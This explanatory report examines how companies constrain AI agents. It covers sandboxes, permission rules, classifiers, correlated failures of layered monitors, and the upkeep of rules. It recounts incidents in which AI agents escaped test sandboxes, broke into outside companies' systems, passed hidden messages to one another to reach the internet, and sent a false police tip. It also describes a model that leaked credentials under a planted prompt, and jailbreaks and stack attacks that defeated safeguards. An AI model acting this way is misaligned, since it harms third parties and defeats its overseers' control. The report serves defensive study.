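Such permissions would have prevented the gym agent's problem, since the booking service records who made each reservation. These permissions are harder to write for a vague goal like "keep our suppliers happy".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes several real cases of agents misusing web access. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins it had reported earlier in the year.

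Claude Haiku 4.5 did not have to escape a sandbox to submit a false police tip through a web form, because it had permission to browse. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and making purchases, but did not mention forms. On July 18, the model sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved killing. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

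Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). It plans to keep access off until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Cutting off access stops false tips, but a company whose agent needs the web cannot do the same.

### Break-ins from test environments in 2026

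Developers test how well new models can hack so that they know what safeguards to add before release. They usually switch off the safeguards against hacking during these tests to measure the model's full ability, so containment depends mostly on the test environment.

In one early test, Anthropic told a version of Claude Mythos to try to escape its sandbox. It escaped and emailed the researcher. It also posted details of what it had done on public websites without being asked, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing*. In the incidents below, nobody had told the models to escape.

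| Models involved | When it happened | When the company found out | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several OpenAI models | Internet access from May 26, break-in at Hugging Face from July 11 | Some warning in late May, full connection made on July 20 | Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | After a second search of old records, begun in August | Access to outside organisations' systems |
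| Claude Opus 4.7 | April or later | July 24 | Access to credentials and several hundred rows of a real company's data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April or later | July 24 | Malicious software ran on 15 outside systems, and the model entered a security company's systems |
| An internal Anthropic model | April or later | July 24 | The model broke into one company's application, then stopped |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to have no internet access and, in most cases, no contact with each other. They used a shared internal service for installing software to leave each other messages and reach the internet. An OpenAI team observed some of this in late May. The next alarm came on July 4, when the agents' activity made the service fail, but the people who handled it did not grasp its significance. OpenAI rebuilt the service by July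 8 and resumed testing, and the agents regained internet access the same day.

OpenAI's agents were looking for answers to a hacking test called ExploitGym and thought that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have them. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security software raised an alert on July 19, 54 days after the agents first reached the internet. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

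The test encouraged this persistence. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 past runs, six of which ended in break-ins at three organisations. Claude was working in a test environment built by a partner company, Irregular. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic could reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic later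 searched about 481 million records and confirmed only one more incident of this severity, which happened in January.

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately left the connection open in its test of Mythos 5, as was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic reports that this practice has since changed.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused some training, isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible, and began building sandboxes in which compromising one component should not be enough to reach the internet. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. It already had such monitors but had not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Staff must now pause the activity after any alert of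 the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

Anthropic paused its hacking tests, moved the riskiest ones to stronger isolation and added a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run. Outside testers must now verify that the sandbox is closed before each evaluation, have the model try to break out under close supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution. They should also write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if somebody has left a connection open. If testers instead write "You do not have internet access", an open connection makes the statement false and may lead the model to conclude that the real websites it finds are part of the simulation.

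### Better engineering or better-behaved models?

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, took up the resulting dispute in September in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). He describes his role as mostly that of a referee. Some people in the dispute regard the incidents as failures of ordinary security engineering, while others expect isolation to weaken as agents become more capable, so that the model's own dispositions matter more.

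The engineering side has a good case. Anthropic's models did not have to break out of anything, and the company believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the connection had been closed as intended. OpenAI had a warning in May. Green adds that when OpenAI rebuilt the affected service in July, it left unrepaired an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating whatever runs code and watching the credentials that turn a small foothold into a large breach. The same advice would apply to a human intruder, and the article describes the attacker's speed and autonomy as the new element.

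However, that speed could change how long a sandbox lasts. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws, and they needed less than a day to get around the July repairs. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a test in which GPT-5.6-Cyber broke out of a virtual machine often enough that the tester considered off-the-shelf products inadequate for agents with hacking skills. Ordinary virtual machines include many features, such as a display, and each one may contain a flaw. In late September, after the first round of improvements, OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model because an agent had again found an unapproved way to communicate with the outside.

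These results are more worrying for sandboxes with many openings than for isolation in general. OpenAI's agents got out through a service meant for installing software. A test with the software already installed would not need that service. Anthropic's new rules for testers permit one outside connection by default, to the model. But agents doing useful work usually need more openings than agents being tested, and each opening gives a capable agent something to attack.

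The companies' own experiments also support putting constraints in the model, because models behaved differently under equally weak containment. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the system prompt and harness of the public ChatGPT. The prompt and harness are outside the weights, but they reduced attacks by changing what the models tried to do. During the real incident, some agents read the messages about the break-in, called it unethical and refused to join.

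In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to a failure of operations than of alignment, because Claude's written reasoning described the targets as simulated. In September, it concluded instead that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been reckless about possible harm. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged the greater risk but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model had stopped on its own during the real incident, but it continued in most reruns from nearby points, so its stopping may have been luck.

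The two diagnoses are compatible. A closed connection would have prevented the harm, and so would a model that stopped when it had good reason to think the targets were real. Developers can influence whether a model stops in such cases, sometimes by accident. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where cheating had earned rewards or could have. In simulations, that model was willing to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. Anthropic's public models did not go as far in the same simulations.

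For now, the engineering side has the better practical advice. Closing a connection is quicker than retraining a model, and Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave. Dispositions are also hard to rely on at scale. Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, but companies run such tests so often that even rare behaviour will occur. The argument for dispositions is strongest for agents that can find unknown flaws by themselves, because their developers cannot count on fixing every flaw first.

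Green also points to a danger that would remain even if every sandbox held. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes, but messages in the shared service changed what other agents did. In a passage Willison quotes, Green compares that service to email, Slack and shared documents, through which people's personal agents could pass instructions to one another. He warns that a worm, an attack that spreads by itself from agent to agent, needs nothing more, although he knows of none outside the laboratory. An email assistant has to read messages from strangers, so the company that runs it cannot close that channel. The company can limit what the assistant may send, but whether the assistant obeys a message from another agent depends on the model. OpenAI is now building training environments to teach its models to distrust such instructions.

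## Do the layers fail together?

A company that cannot close a risky channel usually puts several safeguards on it. The email assistant's model is trained to resist planted instructions, a classifier checks its messages, and a sandbox limits what it can reach. Each safeguard misses some attacks, so the company is counting on them to miss different ones. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses the safety researcher James Reason's comparison of safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up.

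### How correlation changes the arithmetic

Suppose one layer misses a share p of attacks and another misses a share q. The correlation r between their misses is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the layers miss exactly the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the probability that both miss:

pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The term pq is the share of attacks both layers would miss if they failed independently, and the rest is the excess caused by overlap. If each layer misses 5% of attacks, pq is 0.25% and the square root is 4.75%. At r = 0.3, the share that both miss is therefore 0.25% + 0.3 × 4.75%, or about 1.7%.

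| Correlation r | Both layers miss | Share of the first layer's misses that the second also misses | At least one success in 100 independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 15% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 34% | 82% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 62% | 96% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 99% |

At r = 0.3, the second layer still stops two thirds of the attacks that pass the first, so it is worth having. But a company that assumed the layers fail independently would expect an attacker with 100 tries to fail most of the time, when the attacker would usually succeed. Real attempts are not fully independent of each other, so the figures in the last column are probably too high, but the difference between the rows still matters.

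A low correlation can also mislead when one layer is much weaker than the other. If one misses 5% of attacks and the other misses 50%, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.23. At that value, the weaker layer misses every attack the stronger one misses, so it adds no protection.

### The phishing exercise of February 2026

In Anthropic's internal exercise, a researcher sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary collaboration and asked them to run a prompt in Claude Code. The employee ran the prompt, which read like routine instructions but included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of them.

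Training against prompt injection and a classifier that compares actions with the user's request both rely on the user's intent, and here the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concludes that its model-layer defences, which include classifiers, had nothing unusual to catch, and that a human contractor given those instructions would have done the same. An approval prompt would probably not have helped much either, because the employee already believed the task was legitimate.

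The 24 runs measured Claude's behaviour. Anthropic gives no separate result for a classifier, so the claim that one would also have failed is an inference from how such classifiers work. That inference is good for a classifier that relies on the user's intent. A classifier that flagged every transfer of credentials, whoever asked for it, might have stopped the theft, though it would also have blocked some legitimate work. The shared weakness came from both layers relying on the user's intent, so a second language model with different instructions might not have had it.

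Keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach, or blocking the outside address, would have stopped the theft no matter who wrote the prompt. Such limits have gaps too, as Cowork's proxy did, but a more convincing email does not widen them.

Staff nearly gave the attack a second route while investigating it. They shared the working prompt in the company's Slack, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Anthropic added a marker to the thread to detect if an agent picked up the prompt.

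A few attacks of this kind can account for most of the overlap between two layers. Suppose 4% of attacks come through a deceived user and both layers miss all of them, while each layer independently misses 1% of the other attacks. Each layer tested alone would miss about 5% of attacks, so a company that multiplied the two rates would expect 0.25% to pass both. About 4% actually would, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.8 between the layers' misses. An attacker who knew about the weakness would use only deceived users and would nearly always succeed.

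### How often language models make the same mistakes

A monitor from a different developer may still share the agent's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors on multiple-choice questions, with 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% for random choices, and 60% of the time on the second, compared with 33%. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

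These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. They don't measure how often both are wrong, so they are not values of r. If two monitors can only allow or block, the only mistake either can make on a harmful action is to allow it, so their agreement when both are wrong would always be 100%. The results are better read as evidence that models go wrong for similar reasons.

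Similarity also affects how models judge each other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation arose because better models are also more similar to good judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model above a more accurate Llama model. Across 130 models, mistakes also became more similar as models became more capable. The researchers did not test safety monitors, but their results suggest that a monitor may overlook errors it would have made itself.

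Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two such judges are each wrong in 8% of cases, the formula gives about a 4.8% chance that both are wrong on the same case, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent.

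Using models from different developers made little difference to how strongly their errors correlated. In the same study, the correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different developers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a somewhat larger effect in a pool of 15 models, with correlations of 0.53 within a developer's family of models and 0.46 across families. In the test by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of frontier models and small open-weight models correlated at only 0.07, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time, which limits their use as monitors.

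Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. For n judges with an average error correlation ρ, Hossain and colleagues calculate an effective number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Their main group had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, and ρ was 0.206. The effective number of judges is 10 / 2.85, or about 3.5. This measures how much independent evidence the judges' votes contain, but it does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

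Even a correct value of r for every pair may not predict how often all members of a larger group fail together. In Chen's largest test, 67 models from 21 developers attempted 330 maths problems, and all 67 failed the same 17 (5.2%). The correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, but pairwise figures may be too optimistic, so a company with five monitors should count how often all five fail together.

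A majority vote can be wrong even when one of the models is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A safeguard can make better use of a single correct model by blocking an action whenever any monitor flags it, but it then also blocks every harmless action that any monitor wrongly flags.

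### Rules and language models as judges of agent actions

Tests on law and maths questions give only indirect evidence about safeguards. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Four language models judged each action, as did a set of 174 rules that search the action's text for patterns.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
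|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The formula gives a correlation of about 0.43 between the two language models and close to zero between the rules and the first model. The rules were slightly worse than the second model on their own but worked much better in combination with the first. A fifth judge, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, shared errors with the other language models about as much as models from a single developer did with each other.

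Yang also measured what each addition catches that the existing layers miss. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the share of actions that the rules missed from 13.9% to 11.1%, if referring an action to a person counts as a miss. But the extra rules caught nothing that any group of three language models had missed. They would therefore have made an agent already checked by three such models no safer, even though the rules' own miss rate fell.

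A layer that fails independently can still miss a lot, though. On 87 harmful actions in areas the rules were not written for, such as cloud identity and databases, the rules missed 52.9%. Even if its misses are independent, such a layer stops only about half of what its partner lets through. On 558 risky commands from another team's test set, every layer missed most cases, and the overlap between rules and models was about midway between none and complete. Yang found no clear correlation between rules and models in the main test but could not establish that they were independent. Nobody adapted attacks to the rules either, and an attacker who knows a list of text patterns can often find a command that avoids them.

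Monitors can also fail together when they all read the same document. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) studied monitors that approved payments and found that a forged document misled only the monitors that read it. Zanolini therefore gave monitors different records to check, such as the invoice and the company's own list of suppliers, and required approval from monitors with at least two separate sources. On new data, this rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule was equally safe but blocked 7.4%. One attack still defeated every possible way of combining the language models alone. Zanolini stopped it by adding a conventional program that compares the fields of a payment and cannot be persuaded.

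### Attacks on the whole stack

All these correlations depend on which cases the researchers tested. An attacker can look for the cases that every layer misses, so two layers that rarely fail on the same cases in an ordinary test may still fail together under attack.

FAR.AI and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute built a pipeline with an input filter, a model trained to refuse, and an output filter, and tested it on requests for help with weapons. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) report in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* that conventional attacks succeeded 0% of the time, while STACK, an attack designed for layered defences, succeeded 71%. When the researchers developed STACK on one system and used it on another, it succeeded 33% of the time.

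The pipeline was probably weaker than those of the large developers. McKenzie and colleagues built it from open models and, unlike Anthropic, did not train its filters on large sets of specially generated examples. However, they allowed the filters a false-positive rate of 15%, which favoured the defence and is far more than a product could tolerate. The 71% figure therefore cannot be applied to current products, but it does make the 0% less reassuring, since a stack may block every known attack only because nobody designed those attacks for a stack.

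Alotaibi and Ahmed examined why different safeguards fail on the same harmful requests. They put seven safeguards around a small open model and ran separate attacks against each. Some requests succeeded against nearly every safeguard and others against almost none, so the safeguards' results were bound to correlate. As a baseline, they attacked the unprotected model twice, and the two runs correlated at 0.62. No pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that level. The overlap may therefore come mostly from some requests succeeding more easily than others, and the study could not establish that any two safeguards shared a specific flaw.

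The best of the seven, a classifier, reduced the success rate of one kind of attack from 74% to 3%, but a second kind, with a much smaller budget, still succeeded 19% of the time. Estimates based on the individual layers predicted that the complete stack would refuse 60% of a set of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%. A company can avoid such errors only by testing the complete stack with attacks designed for it.

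### What different kinds of training have in common

Developers also combine several training methods in one model. Dung and Mai compared seven methods, some of them still proposals, against seven conditions under which a method might fail. Their comparison is theoretical, and they call it exploratory and uncertain. The table covers five of the methods. Most refusal training, including Anthropic's training on written principles, relies on human feedback and AI feedback. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker system supervises a stronger one. In debate, two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner. Representation engineering finds and adjusts internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty.

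| Might the method fail if ... | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| developers will not accept extra cost or lower performance | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| the model learns early to feign good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
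| narrow bad training spoils behaviour generally | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| judging a task is hardly easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share all six of their failure conditions, and human feedback shares five of them. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to a common training recipe, in which a model first learns its abilities from text and then its limits from feedback. These methods are also the cheapest, so developers have a reason to combine them even though they add the least to each other. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure condition, which makes them a promising pair in theory, but nobody had shown debate working in a state-of-the-art general model when Dung and Mai's paper appeared.

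The table doesn't show how correlated the methods' failures are, because it doesn't estimate how likely each condition is, and two methods exposed to the same condition may not both fail when it occurs. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and other controls around the model. They expect those controls to be valuable additions because they work so differently from training.

### Which pairs overlap most

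The evidence is strongest for pairs of language models and weakest for the pair that matters most here, a trained model and a sandbox.

| Pair | Likely overlap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback and on AI feedback, in one model | Very high | Inferred by Dung and Mai from how the methods work |
| Model and classifier that both rely on the user's intent | Very high when a deceived user passes on the attack | Measured for the model in 25 runs, inferred for the classifier |
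| Two frontier models as monitors | High, even with different developers | Measured by Hossain and colleagues on comparisons of answers |
| Frontier model and small open model | Low, but the small model makes many more errors | Measured in the same study |
| Language model and text rules | Close to zero in one test, moderate in another | Measured by Yang, without an adaptive attacker |
| Trained model and sandbox | Low for actions outside the sandbox's limits, high for harm within them | Inferred |

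The last row needs two answers because a sandbox's failures are systematic. It stops every attempt to open a file outside its limits, however persuasive the attacker is, but it has nothing to block when a departing employee tells the assistant to mail out the client list. The model may also comply, since the request looks like ordinary office work. The two layers are most likely to fail together when the harm looks like the job the company gave the agent, and adding a second sandbox would not help.

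### Shared causes outside the models

Safeguards that work in different ways can still depend on the same machine, setting or person. Claude Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms, but four rely on the virtual machine's own kernel. An agent that gained full control inside the virtual machine could therefore defeat all four at once. Anthropic keeps those four simple and relies mostly on the two it enforces from outside.

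One safeguard can also weaken another, as Cowork's isolation does when it shuts out a company's security software. Similarly, if a company adds three monitors that all refer doubtful actions to the same employee, that employee will have more prompts to review and will tire sooner.

A single configuration mistake can disable safeguards both in the model and around it. In Anthropic's hacking tests, the open connection removed the barrier around the model and also gave the model a reason to treat real targets as simulated, which made its trained caution less likely to take effect.

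Layers can also fail together when the same people handle their alerts. OpenAI's staff had two warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face, and more detectors would have helped little if the same people had received the alerts and responded the same way. When one team writes the rules for both a model's training and its classifier, both sets will probably omit any danger the team has not thought of.

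Even a company that chooses two different monitors may not get them. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of judgements, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the change was the model name recorded with each call. A company that pays one provider for two monitors should also record the model name for each call, because the same model could answer both requests.

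## What does it take to maintain each kind of constraint, and who controls it?

In Yang's test, one monitor changed because the provider switched models without being asked. At a company with an email assistant, models, tools and staff change, and any such change can weaken a constraint or make it block ordinary work.

### The work of changing a constraint

Suppose the company finds that the assistant can get around the ban on outside attachments by sharing a link to the file. An administrator can add a rule against outside links in a few minutes. Blocking the file-sharing site at the proxy is about as quick, but then nobody can use the assistant to download a supplier's catalogue from that site. If the company wants the model itself to be more careful with links, it can only report the problem to the developer and wait.

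| Constraint | How fast it can change | What a change can break | What to redo for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained limit | Usually with the next version of the model | Other behaviour that depends on the same weights | Training and all safety tests |
| System prompt | Minutes | Behaviour that depended on the old wording | Tests of whether the new model obeys it |
| Classifier | Weeks, in two cases at Anthropic in 2026 | It may block more harmless requests or miss more attacks | Tests against attacks, and the fitting of any probe |
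| Permission rule | Minutes to edit, longer to test | Legitimate actions that match the new rule | Tests of what the rule still lets through |
| Sandbox | Four days for OpenAI's repair in July 2026 | Tools that used an opening the company closed | Escape tests, because a more capable model may find new ways out |

OpenAI's agents got around that sandbox repair within a day, so speed alone is a poor measure of upkeep.

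Trained limits require the most testing because the same weights determine everything the model does. Before releasing Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic retested for help with weapons, hacking ability, prompt injection and misaligned behaviour. It also reviewed the training data and commissioned two outside organisations to test the cybersecurity safeguards. Mythos 5.1 was much less likely than Mythos 5 to reach outside its test environment when a task was impossible. But it could still sometimes bypass approvals and the classifier in auto mode, so a company that relies on either has to retest it with the new model.

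### The suspension and repair of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers to block dangerous uses of its hacking skills. Researchers at Amazon found a way around them. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one.

On June 12, the US government issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the ban included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

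Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In its own tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also found these flaws, and every model it tried, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It argued that if every such finding led to a recall, developers could hardly release new models.

The government explained its view in much less detail. Anthropic says the directive cited national security without specifics, and that the company at first received only verbal evidence of a bypass. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* attributes the directive to concern about the model's cybersecurity abilities and notes that the safeguards were meant to block this kind of use.

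The government's concern has a reasonable basis. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so only its safeguards keep the public from using the most capable hacking model of the time. A gap in them could matter more than a similar gap around a weaker model. Anthropic's comparison shows that the examples in Amazon's report required no special ability, but not how far a more determined attacker could have taken the method. The bypass looks minor on the public evidence, but nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic.

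Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

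Anthropic does not mention retraining Fable 5 itself in its account. Retraining would have forced the company to repeat much of its safety testing. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, so it does not predict how well the classifier will work against the next technique.

A public classifier therefore needs permanent staff. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number working on safeguards, and after the suspension it began setting up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for deciding which reports are most urgent. The scale would rate each jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

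The biology classifier needed the opposite change, because it blocked almost every biology question at launch. Anthropic spent several weeks on a rewrite and retraining that ended with an update on August 7 and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about lab results or symptoms now usually get through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

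### Who writes a company's rules

A company that relies on permission rules has to do similar work with far fewer people. It can build on the existing access controls through which agents reach files and mailboxes. But *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that companies designed those controls for people and services, and that they rarely achieve least privilege. Someone therefore has to write narrower rules for the agent.

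Coding policy rules by hand takes so long that people tend to cover only part of a policy. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. The researchers who created the policy had hand-coded only 23 of its rules.

A language model can draft rules from a written policy, but many drafts are faulty. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a program that drafts rules this way and then checks them against the descriptions of the agent's tools. The program repaired or rejected 37% of the drafts for an airline's customer service and 13% of those for a retailer's.

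One policy, for example, required the agent to verify a customer's identity before taking any action. The draft rule blocked every tool until the agent had done so, including the two lookup tools it needed for verification, so no conversation could get past the first step. In a separate run without any checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never have worked.

Other policy drafts permit too much. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a language model had one attempt at each policy. It made mistakes in 62.5% of the policies meant to deny something, often by leaving out an active rule against the action. It also omitted the ownership condition from 60% of the policies that depended on one, so "employees may share their own files" would become "employees may share files". Such a mistake can go unnoticed for a long time,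 because employees complain when a rule blocks their work but have no reason to complain when it allows too much.

Settling what a policy means before generating its code can reduce errors. *AutoCedar* (2026) splits the requirements into small statements for a person or a model to approve. A language model then revises the rules until a verifier confirms that they match the approved statements. The resulting policy was equivalent to the reference policy in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. The other 11% still differed from the reference, and the verifier cannot detect a requirement that the reviewer misunderstood.

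*ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends testing whether the rules cover all the relevant cases, and breaking a rule to check that the tests detect the change. For example, the company could delete the attachment rule from a copy of the system and ask the assistant to mail out the annual accounts.

### How often rules block legitimate work

A strict policy can make an agent useless for some of its work. Mondl and colleagues automatically generated rules for the medical-records policy and applied them to recorded runs of ordinary tasks. The rules blocked 94–100% of the runs in which the agent had tried to change a record. The team presents this as evidence that its rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded ones. It could also mean that the agent would hardly ever be able to update a record.

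The recordings cannot show which, because the agents in them had no chance to respond to a refusal. The two rules that blocked the most calls required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before making a change. A live agent could learn to do both. Mondl and colleagues did not measure how many tasks agents could still complete, but they warn that developers may switch off protections that get in the way too often.

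Yu and colleagues tested live agents and found that the effect on task completion varied greatly with the task. Their airline rules cut the share of the agent's changes that violated policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. Task completion rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. Chance could explain a rise of that size, but forbidden changes often made the task fail anyway, so preventing them may have helped. In a banking test without attacks, task completion fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, and in the worst of their tests it fell by 76 percentage points.

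The main cause was that legitimate tasks sometimes required the agent to act on an address or account it found while reading. The banking rules allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or paid before. These rules block payments to an account number that an attacker plants in an invoice, but they also block the first payment to a new supplier whose account number appears only in the invoice.

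Checking a rule against past records can reveal such problems before the rule takes effect. Yu and colleagues tested their rules on recordings of an agent that had worked without them. In a telecoms test, one rule that had passed all the structural checks would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. A company could test its own rules this way on a month of the email assistant's logs.

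Sandboxes are also usually too coarse, according to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), because they disable useful workflows along with attacks. There is much less published evidence on maintaining sandboxes than on maintaining rules.

### The delay that checks add

Fixed rules take almost no time to run. Those written by Yu and colleagues took about three millionths of a second per decision. When Yu and colleagues had a language model read the conversation and judge each change instead, the average run took 37.1 seconds, up from 21.3. The 250 runs required 347 calls to the model, and a company would pay for each one.

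Writing rules for each task as it arrives causes much of the delay. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a Google system that writes them automatically. Before the agent starts, a language model turns the user's request into a policy, and ordinary code then checks each tool call against it. The checks take under a millisecond, but writing the policy takes 43–148 seconds on average, depending on the model and the test.

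On long tasks, the average time rose from 548 to 679 seconds, which may be acceptable for a job that runs in the background. On short tasks, averages rose from 12–62 seconds to 66–144 seconds. That would annoy an employee trying to send Priya the draft budget.

Agents using Sapien completed nearly as many tasks as unrestricted ones. On the short tasks, they completed one to five fewer out of 97. Some failures occurred because the system writes its rules before it has access to the data. One user asked for the "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury", so the rule rejected the right hotel. Refusals were rare on short tasks, but 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed.

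### How rules go stale

A correct rule can become wrong without anyone editing it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same. The permission check still recognises the tool and allows the call. Zhou and Zhang propose describing what each tool can read, send and change, so that a program could compare the description with the company's policy. Someone would also have to keep those descriptions up to date.

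Approvals can also remain in force after the reasons for them no longer apply. Suppose an employee approves a message to a contact at a supplier, but the contact leaves the supplier before the assistant sends it. The approval is still on record, although the message should no longer go out. Cancelling the assistant's permission may not stop a request it has already submitted to another service.

Limits on individual agents may fail when several share a task. If a company wants to buy one laptop and gives two agents permission to buy one each, it may end up with two. A shared record of purchases prevents this only if each agent checks the record and reserves the purchase in one step.

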